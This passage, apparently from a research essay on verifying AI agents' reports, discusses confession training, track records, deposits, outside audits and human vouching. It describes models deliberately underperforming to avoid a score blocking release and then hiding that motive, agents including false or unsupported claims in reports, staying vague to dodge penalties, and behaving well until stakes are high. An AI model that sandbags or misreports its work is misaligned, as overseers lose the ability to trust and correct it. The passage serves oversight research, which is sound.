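A model could also admit a small fault and leave out a serious one. A judge can easily verify the admission, but confirming that nothing worse happened may be as hard as checking the whole task. Barak and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they tested whether models deliberately do badly. After confession training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it gave them to avoid a score that would prevent its release.

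In most of their other tests, training made the model more likely to admit misbehaviour clearly. Results were mixed when they gave confessions to an AI monitor, which in many cases did worse with confessions than with the model's reasoning trace, though some of these tests measured the influence of hints rather than wrongdoing. They also note that a model may answer honestly about the instructions on its list and still not mention a problem nobody thought to ask about. All of this work comes from OpenAI, and neither publication reports whether people make better decisions after reading a confession.

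### Track records, deposits and vouching

The company behind the agent had nothing to lose in any of these trials. A track record could give it something to lose if customers leave when the record is bad. People can use a track record to tell a helpful assistant from an unhelpful one, as participants did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues once they learned the correct answers. But a developer can't use it to work out which of a good agent's reports are false.

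A short record is enough to expose a poor agent. If 37% of an agent's reports contain a false or unsupported claim, as in the sample that Yang and colleagues examined, five careful checks have about a 90% chance of finding at least one such report. Showing that an agent is very good takes much longer. A developer would need 59 reports in a row without a false claim to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, and 299 for the same confidence that it is below 1%. At half an hour per check, the 59 reports would take about 30 hours, and the company might update the agent before she finished. A record of routine work also gives little protection against an agent that behaves well until the stakes are high.

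The argument for a deposit is theoretical, and it depends on customers catching enough of the false reports. Suppose a company earns $5 per report and forfeits $50 whenever a customer proves that a report is false, and customers catch half of the false ones. Over 100 reports, a company with a 1% rate of false reports earns $500 and expects to forfeit $25. A company with a 37% rate also earns $500 but expects to forfeit $925, so it would not offer the deposit. If customers catch only 20% of the false reports, the second company expects to forfeit $370 and can profitably offer the deposit too.

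A deposit therefore needs someone to settle disputes and logs good enough for customers to detect and prove false claims. About 9% of FaithDetector's accusations were wrong, which is too many for automatic penalties. A company could also protect its deposit by making its agent's reports vague. Yang and colleagues raise the same concern about training, where penalising only false claims would reward an agent for leaving things out. A guarantee that pays for repairs would reduce the customer's losses, even if it did not help her recognise a bad report.

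An outside evaluator can check an agent once for many customers, but needs enough access to find the problem. In the blind audit by Marks and colleagues, the only team that failed was the one limited to conversation, so a certificate from an evaluator with only chat access would deserve much less weight. Even a thorough certificate describes only the general behaviour of the version the evaluator examined, so the developer still has to judge the report in front of her.

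People inside an organisation can also vouch for a particular piece of work. Yang and colleagues suggest adding checks of the agent's claims to existing reviews, citing the argument by Baltes and colleagues that developers can rely on institutional processes rather than on an assistant alone. A team could, for example, require whoever approves a change to the payment system to open the record of the verifying step and note which version it tested. This would take a few minutes and make one person answerable for the check, but a reviewer in a hurry could copy the version number from the agent's report.
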